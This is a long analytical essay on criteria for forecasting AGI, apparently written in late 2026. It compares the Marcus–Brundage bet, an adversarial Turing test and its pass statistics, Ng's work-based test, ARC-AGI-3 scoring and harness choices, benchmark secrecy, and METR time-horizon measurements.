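| Follow a new film and answer questions about its plot and characters | Ordinary adult | Probably feasible |
| Do the same for a new novel | Ordinary adult | Probably feasible |
| Write short biographies and obituaries of *New York Times* quality without obvious inventions | Ordinary adult | Probably feasible |
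| Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours and solve original puzzles in it | Ordinary adult | Close |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Expert | Probably feasible |
| Reliably write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert | Expert | Depends on how strictly judges read "bug-free" |
| Write Pulitzer-calibre books, fiction and non-fiction | Most proficient humans | No clear case |
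| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays | Most proficient humans | No clear case |
| Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre discoveries | Most proficient humans | Arguable, from mathematics |
| Convert arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check | Most proficient humans | Close |

The evidence on games comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which a system explores unfamiliar environments without instructions. AGI Society reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between requests. It needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. These results are impressive, but "almost any new video game" also includes games that require fast reactions.

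In September 2026, as AGI Society also reports, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. An internal model more capable than Astra produced the proof, and OpenAI then used Astra to convert it into a form a computer could check. Judges might count the solution as a Nobel-calibre discovery, although solving an old problem isn't necessarily "paradigm-shifting". Astra's conversion is good evidence for the bet's proof-conversion task, but an amendment requires success on all 20 of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics.

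If the judges accept the four ordinary tasks, the legal briefs and the proofs, AI has completed six tasks and needs two more. The bet would then depend on the code and the discovery, unless AI writes an exceptional book or screenplay. Early forecasters favoured Marcus, and the 54 people forecasting on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* put his chance of winning at 83%. According to *2025 in AI predictions*, Marcus predicted that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025. His count is stricter than the bet's, which rules out ten completely separate systems but allows some tailoring to each task.

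The main objection to the list is that it's too hard. AI must do at least eight of the ten tasks, and four are at the level of the most proficient humans, so it must manage at least two of those four. Hardly any person could do eight. *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, from the market research company Forrester, argues that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence, which seems right. A win for Brundage would be strong evidence of general intelligence, but Marcus could win even if AI had reached an ordinary person's level.

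The bet deals better than the Metaculus questions do with tasks that AI could perform but that no company expects to profit from. Its judges decide whether a task is technically feasible at modest cost, roughly $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort. The drawback is that the judges have broad discretion and must estimate what a system could do if somebody tried.

Changing the strong AGI question to require any three of its four tests would be a mistake. The question would no longer depend on the Ferrari assembly test, but a system could also skip the Turing test, the only open-ended one. Allowing failures works when the list is long and no single test provides most of the evidence of generality.

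### The long, informed, adversarial Turing test

Barnett later went the other way, with a single test that he tried to make as demanding as possible. He opened Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) on 19 July 2022. An AI must pretend to be human while judges try to tell it apart from real people, whom Barnett calls confederates. The format is free as long as it allows natural language. The other terms have exact definitions:

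- "Long" means that the AI communicates with the judges for at least two consecutive hours.
- "Informed" means that every judge and every confederate has an expert-level understanding of current AI and the ways it fails.
- "Adversarial" means that the judges do their best to unmask the AI and the confederates do their best to show that they are human.
- The AI "passes" if at least 50% of the judges rate it as more human than at least 20% of the confederates.

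The question resolves on the date someone publishes a credible document showing a pass. Metaculus administrators check the design and try to exclude cheating, conflicts of interest and participants who ignored the rules. In late 2025 the median forecast from 175 forecasters was 10 May 2029.

These definitions fill most of the gaps in the strong AGI question. They also make the test harder as time passes, because the judges must know the weaknesses of current systems. A trick that exposed GPT-4 may not work on Astra, but judges can learn new ones. Updating a fixed set of exam questions, by contrast, would change the test.

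### How detectable an AI could be and still pass

The pass rule is more lenient than it sounds. With five confederates, for example, 20% of them is one person, so a judge who ranks all six participants by how human they seem counts in the AI's favour unless the AI comes last. If the judge cannot tell the AI from the humans, the AI is equally likely to take any of the six places, so it avoids last place with probability 5/6.

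With ten judges, at least five must count in the AI's favour. If they decide independently, the probability of a pass is

P(pass) = Σ C(10, k) (5/6)ᵏ (1/6)¹⁰⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 5 to 10, ≈ 99.8%.

A perfect imitator would almost never fail by bad luck, whereas it would miss the Loebner silver medal nearly a third of the time. But the same calculation works for an AI that judges often do catch:

| Chance that each judge ranks the AI last | Chance that the AI passes |
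|---|---|
| 17% (guessing) | 99.8% |
| 33% | 92% |
| 50% | 62% |
| 60% | 37% |
| 70% | 15% |
| 80% | 3% |

If each judge identifies the AI half the time, three times as often as by guessing, the AI still passes more often than not. Its chance of passing is even when judges identify it about 55% of the time. With a much larger panel, the AI would almost certainly pass if the identification rate were clearly below 50% and fail if it were clearly above.

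Requiring the AI to outrank two of the five confederates would make the rule stricter. A perfect imitator would then have a 4/6 chance of satisfying each judge and a 92% chance of passing overall. Requiring three would cut the chance of passing to 62%, so tightening the rule this way soon requires more judges to avoid failing good imitators.

It is optimistic to assume that the judges' verdicts are independent, since judges who see the same blunder will reach the same verdict. If all ten always agreed, the panel would be no better than one judge. A perfect imitator would pass only 83% of the time, and an AI that judges catch 80% of the time would pass 20% of the time.

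Repeated attempts are a bigger problem. Even with independent judges, an AI that each judge catches 80% of the time has about a 49% chance of passing at least once in twenty tests. A replacement question should therefore require organisers to announce each test in advance and publish every result.

### How close the experiments come

If there is only one confederate, Barnett's rule becomes the familiar requirement that at least half of the judges choose the AI over the person. GPT-4.5 easily met that standard in Jones and Bergen's 2025 experiment, but those chats lasted only five minutes.

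*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) added an experiment with 15-minute chats. In it, 205 online workers played 396 games, which they could not end early. The median conversation had 22 messages. GPT-5, with the persona that GPT-4.5 had used, won 59% of its games. LLaMa-3.1-405B, an older model from Meta, won 56%, and ELIZA won 17%. GPT-5 and LLaMa both passed by the usual standard.

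The extra time may still have helped the judges. Using the same persona, LLaMa won 65% of the five-minute games among online workers, compared with 56% of the fifteen-minute games. The drop is small enough to be chance, but this is the fairest comparison available because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 and the researchers had to replace it with a different model. A two-hour test is eight times as long as the fifteen-minute games.

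It's less clear how much expert judges would add. Participants who reported knowing more about language models were no better at spotting them. That is some evidence against the value of an "informed" test, but people can be familiar with chatbots without being experts in how they fail. Jones and Bergen suggest recruiting experts, paying for correct answers and running tests of an hour or more.

Payment and cooperation seem to make a Turing test harder to pass. Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025), in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, tested Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model. In the simple test, a person chatted with it for two minutes and then guessed whether it was human. In the enhanced test, a judge spent five minutes chatting with the model and a real person side by side, and both humans earned a bonus if the judge guessed correctly. When the model was instructed to act human,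 correct answers rose from 44% in the simple test to 71% in the enhanced test. The tests differed in several ways, so nobody can tell how much the bonus contributed. A 2026 model would also be much harder to identify.

They also criticise Jones and Bergen for having participants switch between judging and answering, with no bonus and no quiz on the rules. They think a machine that beats humans at seeming human is a sign of a badly run test, since a machine should be judged human at most 50% of the time. Jones and Bergen reply that some people seem more human than others, so an AI can outdo most of them. Both could be true, since judges compare participants with their own idea of a human, and casual players have little reason to try to match it.

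Other studies had found older models easy to identify. Rahimov and colleagues describe one with no time limit, in which judges identified GPT-4 Turbo 97% of the time, and another in which judges identified ChatGPT-4 in nine out of ten seven-minute sessions. The length of the conversations alone doesn't explain the difference from later results, because the Finnish experiment in *Cultural Competence in Context* used games of 30 to 100 minutes and judges did no better than chance against ChatGPT 5.2.

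However, judges in those long games completed only about five rounds on average, each with one question and two answers, and the software told the model to match the length of the human's answer. Many judges relied on slang and grammar, which misled them more often than not. Those who probed for known weaknesses of language models did better, although there were only 24 such rounds. This supports Barnett's insistence on informed judges, and it is more direct evidence than the survey answers against it in the American experiments.

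The larger or more unusual studies of 2026 are even further from his standard. Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026), in *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, ran 72,191 tests with 1,916 human judges and 37 AI systems, but spread them over six narrow tasks such as captioning images and estimating colours. According to 上观新闻's *AI首次通过“视频图灵测试”，半数人被骗* (2026), the American company Tavus announced that 26 of 54 people had taken its video model for a person, but each call lasted one minute. Agarwal (2026), in *AI chatbots are so good at pretending to be human*, reports that seven chatbots acting as judges identified only three AI participants in 98 tests, but this does not show how human experts would perform.

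Apparently no published experiment has combined two hours of questioning with expert judges and expert confederates. Existing results show that the ordinary Turing test can no longer serve as a criterion for AGI, and they make a pass on this harder test more plausible, but they would not justify resolving Barnett's question.

### Objections to using a Turing test

A Turing test rewards an AI for lying about what it is. In the comments on Manifold's *AGI When?*, a market on a high-quality Turing test, one participant predicted that nobody would ever train an AI to lie well enough to pass. That prediction was wrong for short conversations. UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans* quotes Jones saying that it is "relatively easy to prompt these models to be indistinguishable from humans". Anyone can also retrain a model with downloadable weights, such as LLaMa, without asking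 its developer. Keeping up a false life story in front of experts for two hours is harder, though, and a commercial model might refuse to do it.

Judges can also catch an AI for being too fast or too knowledgeable. A participant who answers questions on medieval law, organic chemistry and Finnish poetry within seconds is obviously not a person. In Jones and Bergen's experiments, one of the most reliable reasons for judging a participant to be human was that they didn't know something. A delay before each message can hide the AI's speed, but the AI must also pretend not to know things.

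Another commenter on Manifold defended this as intentional, arguing that passing requires more than intelligence, so a pass removes all possibility of doubt. This argument supports treating a pass as evidence of AGI, but it does little to justify using the test to date AGI's arrival. If a generally intelligent system arrives in 2027 and the first system that convincingly impersonates a human arrives in 2031, the question will resolve to 2031.

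A better solution is to give the humans more help. Rahimov and colleagues suggest letting both sides use the internet and other AI systems. The forecasting group Samotsvety (2023) defined AGI as a system that can pass an adversarial Turing test in which its human rival ranks in the top 5% of people and can consult specialists in different fields. Judges could then no longer identify the AI by its wide knowledge, and the test would come closer to measuring ability.

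Finally, perhaps nobody will run the test, because someone has to recruit the experts and a laboratory gains little from proving that its product can deceive people. The cost is not prohibitive. If ten judges each interview six participants separately for two hours, the judges spend 120 hours and the five confederates another 100, which comes to $44,000 at $200 an hour. A single shared session would need only 30 hours of people's time.

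A 2002 bet between Mitch Kapor, a software entrepreneur, and Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, is the best hope of a scheduled test. Kapor bet that no machine would pass a Turing test by 2029. Human judges will interview computers and people by text, and Kurzweil wins if the judges cannot reliably tell which are the computers. One trader on Manifold understood that Long Bets, the site that hosts the wager, had committed to organising a test in 2029, although others expected one of the two men to concede instead.

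In Barnett's (2020) Metaculus question on this bet, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, 525 forecasters put the chance at 85%. In the same copy of the page, the long, informed, adversarial test has only even odds of being passed by May 2029. Stricter rules for the judges probably explain part of the gap, and the prospect of an actual test may explain some of the rest. Samotsvety avoids waiting for a test to be held by dating AGI from the development of a system *capable* of passing, but someone must then decide whether the system could have passed a test it never took.

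### A Turing test based on work

In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), the computer scientist Andrew Ng proposes the Turing-AGI Test, which keeps the Turing test's judge but doesn't require the AI to imitate a human. The participant, either an AI or a skilled professional, gets a computer with internet access and ordinary software such as a browser and Zoom. The judge designs several days of work and doesn't reveal it beforehand. For example, the participant might train as a call-centre operator, then take calls and receive feedback. The AI passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human.

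Ng argues that fooling people was always the wrong target. In the Loebner contests, programs perhaps benefited more from imitating human typing errors than from intelligence. The problem with fixed benchmarks is that developers end up tuning their models to them, at least indirectly. Letting a judge set any task avoids both problems, and an AI isn't penalized for being faster or more knowledgeable than a person. Having the AI work for several days with feedback also tests whether it can learn a job and keep doing it, which neither Metaculus bundle does.

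Ng's proposal can't yet be used as a forecasting question because he doesn't specify how many tasks the AI must complete, who chooses the judge, or how to decide whether two pieces of work are equally good. The number of tasks matters most. An AI that passes a test made up only of call-centre work has shown only that it can do that job. If the judge instead sets twenty different jobs and the AI must match a professional in all of them, the date will again depend on the job it takes longest to master. A question based on Ng's test would therefore need a rule like Marcus and Brundage's, with a pass mark below 100%.

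## Hidden and unfamiliar tests

Developers cannot train a system for Ng's test because its tasks are secret. When a test is published, developers can train a model on its questions, or on thousands like them, and the model's score then rises faster than its ability at anything else.

Organisers can respond by keeping the items secret, in what is called a held-out test, or by making each task so unlike the others that practice helps little. The best-known attempt to do both is ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle tests that the AI researcher François Chollet began in 2019.

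### How developers can train for questions they haven't seen

In the first two editions, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. No two puzzles use the same rule, and the official scores come from puzzles the organisers keep private, so memorising answers doesn't help.

ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the third edition, explains how developers can still prepare for hidden puzzles. A model invents new puzzles of the same type and tries to solve them, and a program checks the answers. The developer trains the model on the reasoning behind the correct answers, then repeats the process over millions of puzzles. By then, most of the hidden puzzles resemble something the model has practised.

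The foundation, which runs the tests, believes this happened to both early editions, whether or not developers intended it. Its evidence includes a run of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The prompt did not mention ARC-AGI and showed the grids as plain numbers, yet in its reasoning the model called 3 green and 6 magenta, the colours ARC-AGI assigns to those numbers. Gemini had almost certainly trained on a lot of ARC-AGI material. But the public puzzles are widely available online, so this doesn't show that Google deliberately trained for the test, or how much of the score came from that training.

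This kind of training bypasses what Chollet calls "developer-aware generalization", the ability to handle tasks that neither the system nor its developers have encountered before. A chess program faces new positions in almost every game, but its programmers knew it would be playing chess, so its success doesn't demonstrate this ability. By this standard, secret questions are not enough if developers know the format. The safest test is one that did not exist when the developer finished training the system.

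### Metaculus's plan for a new test every year

In August 2022, Metaculus announced that it was "strongly considering" a test of that kind. *Annual AGI Benchmarking Event* proposed running a set of tests each year on the most general AI systems available, and changing the tasks every time without telling developers what to expect. It cited Chollet's idea as a reason.

The event would also have supplied one-year forecasting questions. Forecasters would have quickly learned from the yearly results how well they understood AI progress, whereas no one has yet been scored on the weak AGI question. Metaculus also wanted to measure generality on a scale fine enough to rank even the weakly general systems of 2022, instead of giving a yes-or-no verdict.

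A graded measure is hard to combine with new tasks. If the best score rises from 40% one year to 60% the next, the systems may have improved or the new tasks may have been easier. To account for this, organisers could run last year's systems on the new tasks too, or test people on every set and report the AI scores relative to theirs. Metaculus had not chosen a method when it published the plan, and asked readers for ideas.

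One reader replied that the event might do more harm than good. The reader argued that people are good at making numbers go up, so a famous yearly contest would push developers to improve AI faster. The reader held this view weakly but said that at least three other people working at or associated with Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, agreed. Metaculus called the concern "important and valid" and said it should not go ahead with the event until it had consulted several disinterested parties and thought carefully about the consequences, probably with the help of forecasts.

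The later history of ARC-AGI supports part of this objection. The foundation offers large prizes, and Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that 8,466 teams submitted 98,208 entries to its two competitions this year. A well-publicised test clearly attracts effort, but it may not speed up the leading laboratories, which have strong commercial reasons to improve their models anyway.

Metaculus apparently never held the event. *Metaculus Year in Review 2022*, by then-chief executive Gaia Dempsey, lists 13 new tournaments and a new AI forecasting team but does not mention the event.

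### How ARC-AGI-3 works

ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation launched on 25 March 2026, replaces the static puzzles with small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and has at most five keys, an undo button and a click. Nobody explains the rules or the aim, so the player has to experiment. The designers left out letters, numbers and familiar symbols, and rejected games that were too similar to each other or to existing video games. Each game waits for the player's next move, which avoids the dispute over pausing in Montezuma's Revenge.

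The score measures how few actions a system needs compared with people who were also playing for the first time. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the AI takes a, the AI scores

S = (h / a)²

for that level, with a cap slightly above 100%. Taking twice as many actions as the baseline therefore earns 25%, and taking ten times as many earns 1%. An unfinished level earns nothing. Later levels count for more: in a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1/15 and the last 5/15. The final score is the average over all games.

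Squaring the efficiency ratio makes a high score hard to reach. A system that finishes every level with the same efficiency needs a ratio of √0.85, or 0.92, to score 85%, so it can use only about 8% more actions than the baseline. A system that matched people on the first level of every game and then got stuck would score 6.7%.

The human baseline is higher than "human level" suggests. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation could include a game if at least two of them finished it. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it, so those who gave up are not counted. OpenAI estimated from the game logs that the average tester would score 48% on the public games. A question with an 85% threshold would therefore require a score well above the average person's, though many readers think of an average person when they hear "AGI".

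The foundation divides the games into three sets:

- **Public (25 games).** Anyone can play these, and they are easier than the rest. The foundation never puts scores on them on its official leaderboard.
- **Semi-private (55 games).** The foundation uses these to test commercial models over the internet, which means that the developer's computers receive the games.
- **Fully private (55 games).** These are for the annual competition, and the foundation shares them with very few partners.

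The hidden games deliberately use different mechanics from the public ones, so developers who generate millions of imitations of the public games should gain less than they would have with the earlier editions. To show how poorly a public score measures ability, the foundation also released a program that gets 100% on the public set by replaying human moves.

The best model at launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5% on the semi-private games. Newer models did no better that spring. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8%. GPT-6 Astra's two scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, followed on 3 September.

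### Why one model has two scores

In the standard harness, the model receives the current state of the game and replies with its next action and any notes for later turns. The model can read those notes on later turns, but the harness discards its private reasoning from before each reply. OpenAI wrote in July that the harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters.

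The other harness, which the foundation calls a provider adapter, uses the developer's own system for managing memory. It keeps Astra's private reasoning from one turn to the next. When the conversation grows too long, the adapter condenses it into a summary (called compaction) instead of cutting off the beginning.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (29 July 2026) argues that the standard harness understates what a model can do. Under that harness, GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again before every move because it could not see the plans behind its earlier moves. When OpenAI turned on retained reasoning and compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text. OpenAI uses both settings in ChatGPT and its coding product Codex, so the official score came from a set-up that few customers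 would encounter.

OpenAI wants its models to score well, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra support the main point. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that runs with the adapter scored higher and cost less than standard runs at every level of reasoning effort. The best standard run cost $26,098, while the adapter run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817.

Lost reasoning may not explain the whole gap. With its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra presumably had little private reasoning to lose, yet it scored 35.2% with the standard harness and 96.7% with the adapter. The way the adapter handles a long history probably also matters a great deal. With the standard harness, Astra did worse on "low" effort, at 17.5%, than on "none", possibly because a model with reasoning switched off does more of its thinking in the visible reply, which the harness keeps.

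The foundation keeps the standard harness partly because it gives every company's model the same interface, which makes the scores comparable. The foundation also believes that a future AGI should be able to manage with this harness by deciding for itself what to write down. A third reason is that a more elaborate harness may supply the ability that the test is supposed to find in the model. In one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on its own and 97.1% with a harness that researchers at Duke University had built while working on a few of the public games. In another game, where the harness's strategy did not fit, the model scored 0% either way.

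*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness called Schema, which has the model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happens in the game and use it to plan. Sol scored 95.35% on the public games with Schema, compared with 38.3% using OpenAI's settings and 13.3% with the standard harness. The Schema score is slightly inflated because the researchers used a higher reasoning setting to rerun any game that scored below 80%, then kept the better result.

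OpenAI's adapter contains no strategy for these games, so the objection to specially built harnesses, though sound, does not apply to it. The adapter preserves the model's reasoning between moves, and the foundation let its human testers remember theirs too. The adapter is the fairer choice for a question about what an AI system can do. It is a worse choice for ranking companies, because each company can design its own adapter and outsiders cannot see the preserved reasoning.

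Journalists soon confused the adapter scores with the standard harness scores. The most widely shared comparison put Astra's 99.9% beside Sol's 7.8%, but Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that the first figure came from the adapter and the second from the standard harness. On the same harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in under two months, so Constantin's headline understates how much the model itself improved. Sol had the same kind of memory in OpenAI's July experiment and reached only 38.3%, on easier games.

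### When did a system first score above 85%?

Suppose a forecasting question had asked in March 2026 when an AI would first score above 85% on ARC-AGI-3. That threshold would have been a natural choice because it was the one for the grand prize on the earlier editions. Depending on its other terms, the question could have resolved almost immediately or still be open.

| What the question accepts | First result above 85% |
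|---|---|
| Any score, on any set | Spring 2026: the foundation's replay program, 100% on the public games |
| A score by an AI model, on any set and with any harness | Summer 2026 at the latest: Schema, about 99% on the public games |
| A score that the foundation verified on the semi-private games, with any harness | 3 September 2026: GPT-6 Astra, 99.9% |
| The same, but only with the standard harness | None by early December 2026; the best score is 81.2% |

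The first reading is silly because the replay program has no intelligence, but the words "first score above 85%" allow it. The last two are both reasonable, and a forecaster who expected one could score badly if the judge chose the other. The question therefore has to specify the harness.

The choice of harness also affects how the companies' models compare. According to Faisal, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard harness with 81.2%, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra with 70.3% and Google's Gemini 4 Argon with 49.8%. With provider adapters, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% and Gemini 97.5%. The adapter scores are saturated, but the standard scores still separate the models. Forecasting when the standard score will pass 85% now partly means predicting how well models take notes.

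### What secrecy costs

When a model takes a secret test over the internet, its developer receives the questions. If the developer stores them, it could later train on them, deliberately or by accident. A commenter on Metaculus's 2022 proposal foresaw this problem and wondered whether companies might agree not to record the test.

The foundation faced this problem in June 2026, when it decided not to run the semi-private games on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 because of Anthropic's data retention terms. The decision protected the games but left one of the strongest models of the time out of the official results. If Fable 5 could have scored 85%, a question requiring a verified score would still not have resolved, and its resolution date would have depended on a contract as well as on AI progress. The obstacle evidently no longer applied by December, at least for Fable 5.2, since that model has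 an official score.

The annual competition avoids the problem by running entries offline on the organisers' side, so entrants never see the fully private games. But companies don't hand over their best models to be run that way, so those games only test systems that entrants are willing to submit and publish. This year, those systems were good but not the best. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs had the winning score on ARC-AGI-3, 72.56%. The $700,000 grand prize for that edition remains unclaimed.

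Outsiders also cannot check secret questions for mistakes. Researchers found the faulty virology questions in MMLU only because the test was public. With a hidden test, forecasters have to trust the organisers to find errors and admit them. A few faulty questions can make a high threshold impossible to reach.

Replacing the questions every year would reduce the risk from leaks, but it would be expensive. To get 135 games for ARC-AGI-3, the foundation built 414 and tested them on 486 people, who each received $115–140 a session plus $5 for every game solved. At one session each, the base fees would total $56,000–68,000. The in-house studio that designed the games surely cost more, and its developers often found it harder to think of something new than to program it.

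### Hard tests that fell anyway

FrontierMath Tier 4 became saturated even though the research group Epoch AI, which assembled its 50 or so mathematics problems, published almost none of them. When Epoch launched the set in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), and Epoch declared the set saturated.

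Access to FrontierMath's problems was restricted, but OpenAI had funded the benchmark and could see many of the problems and solutions, although Epoch held some back. Leaked answers are a poor explanation for Astra's score of 97.6%. In a set that size, Astra could have missed only about one problem, so it must have solved nearly all the ones OpenAI had never seen. AI has since gone beyond problems with known answers. Faisal mentions a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, which Levent Alpöge produced with Claude.

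Scores on the hidden part of ARC-AGI-2 also rose sharply this year. The winning entry in 2025 had scored 24.03% and made heavy use of artificially generated training puzzles, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). In the results announced on 4 December 2026, four teams passed 85%. Yi-Chia Chen came first with 91.25% and won what EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) describes as the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize.

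In these cases, the systems mostly had the abilities that the hidden tests measured, but those abilities were narrow. FrontierMath measures mathematics, and ARC-AGI-2 measures the ability to find rules in coloured grids. Keeping the questions secret makes a score more trustworthy, but it doesn't broaden the ability being tested. A forecasting question can still resolve falsely if its writer treats a trustworthy score on a narrow test as proof of general intelligence.

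ARC Prize defines AGI as a system that can learn any skill a human can, just as efficiently. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it warned that saturating the test would not be "proof of achieving AGI", and it repeated the warning after Astra's result. The games are small, their rules never vary at random, and each has a definite end. Much of what people do has none of these properties.

Astra's success was still informative, because the foundation had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after AI learned to finish the games. With the adapter, Astra instead used an average of 51.7% fewer actions per level than the human baseline. This is evidence against the view that AI could only succeed at unfamiliar games by trying huge numbers of moves.

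Each edition has also lasted less time than the one before. ARC-AGI-1 remained difficult for about five years and ARC-AGI-2 for less than two, while Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 within 162 days of its launch. The foundation plans ARC-AGI-4 for the first quarter of 2027, and Faisal reports that it will require systems to create new ideas rather than apply known ones.

A new edition gives researchers a test that current systems fail, but it creates a problem for question writers. A question tied to ARC-AGI-3 could resolve on an ability that the organisers themselves do not regard as AGI. A question tied to "the latest edition of ARC-AGI" would avoid that but might never resolve, because the foundation designs each edition around what AI still cannot do. It could resolve only when the designers could no longer find a task that people can do and AI cannot. That is close to the foundation's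 own idea of AGI, but the date would also depend on the designers' imagination and on whether they still had funding to look for such tasks.

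## How long a task AI can finish alone, and how much paid work it can deliver

A system can master hidden puzzles and still be unable to do a week's work without supervision. Two newer measures test the ability to do such work more directly. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model can complete at a given success rate. The Remote Labor Index counts how many real freelance projects an AI can deliver to a professional standard. Both use units that people outside AI research understand, which makes them attractive for forecasting questions. A time horizon also has no maximum, so in principle models can't reach the top of the scale as they can on an exam.

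### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's published figures up to May 2026 come from at most 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second, and none takes more than 30 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure:

1. Skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, attempt each task against the clock. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. If it has no reliable times for a task, it uses an expert's estimate.
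2. The AI attempts each task about six times, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the AI's chance of success from the logarithm of the task's length.
4. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it crosses 80%.

The hours in a time horizon always refer to how long a person would take to do the task. An AI is typically several times faster on the tasks it completes, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that it works for two hours.

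The curve is a logistic function, for which METR (2026) gives the formula

p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here p(t) is the chance of success on a task of length t, h is the 50% horizon, and β is the slope, which determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the chance is exactly 50%.

Even near a model's 50% horizon, its chance of success can vary widely between tasks of similar length. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

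### Converting a 50% horizon into an 80% one

Solving the formula for the length at which the chance of success is q gives

t = h × (1/q − 1)^(1/β)

For q = 0.8, this is h divided by 4^(1/β). In *tdko's Shortform*, tdo (2025) quotes METR's original figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. The first is about 5.5 times the second, which implies a slope of 0.81. With other slopes, the same 50% horizon would give very different results:

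| Slope β | 80% horizon, if the 50% horizon is 2 h 17 min |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9 min |
| 0.6 | 14 min |
| 0.81 (GPT-5) | 25 min |
| 1 | 34 min |
| 2 | 69 min |

METR can't measure the slope of the curve very precisely, because it depends heavily on a few failures at easy tasks. In one check, METR altered the data for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as if the model had succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, because the curve became steeper and crossed 50% at a shorter task length. A question that resolves on the 50% horizon could therefore resolve later because a model had become more reliable at easy tasks.

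The 80% figure is closer to what an employer would want, though a worker who fails one task in five is still not very reliable. On GPT-5's curve, the 99% horizon would be about 29 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more tasks, and a few broken tasks could ruin the estimate.

### What forecasters expected

Forecasters soon began using the rate at which horizons double to estimate when AGI would arrive. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) suggested that very fast progress would have meant a 50% horizon of eight hours by August 2025. GPT-5 fell well short of that, but horizons had been doubling about every 135 days that year, faster than the historical average of about 210 days.

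The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters" with strong records, asked about the 80% horizon between 20 April and 11 May 2026. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports these medians:

| Group | Longest 80% horizon by the end of 2026 | Year the 80% horizon reaches eight hours |
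|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

When the survey opened, the record was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published an estimate of 3 hours 6 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. That almost matched the experts' forecast for the end of the year, which was still more than seven months away.

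Getting from 3 hours 6 minutes to eight hours takes about 1.4 doublings. METR had measured one doubling every 131 days since 2023, and at that rate the increase would take about six months, until November 2026. The median expert evidently expected the trend to slow a great deal.

Forecasters have underestimated AI progress before. In late 2025, LEAP's median expert predicted that the best score on a set of hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. A new OpenAI model reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes a January forecast of a 24-hour time horizon at 50% success by the end of the year. By early March, Cotra, who works at METR, thought this was much too low and guessed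 over 100 hours, if it could still be measured.

### Running out of long tasks

METR was already finding it difficult to measure how long a task AI can finish alone. In January 2026, METR (2026) increased the number of tasks that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but it had timed people on only five of them, and the other lengths are estimates. Within weeks, METR (2026) described the expanded suite as nearly saturated. When a model succeeds at most of the longest tasks, there is little data to show at what task length its success rate falls to 50%, so the error bars become very wide. For Claude Opus 4.6, the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

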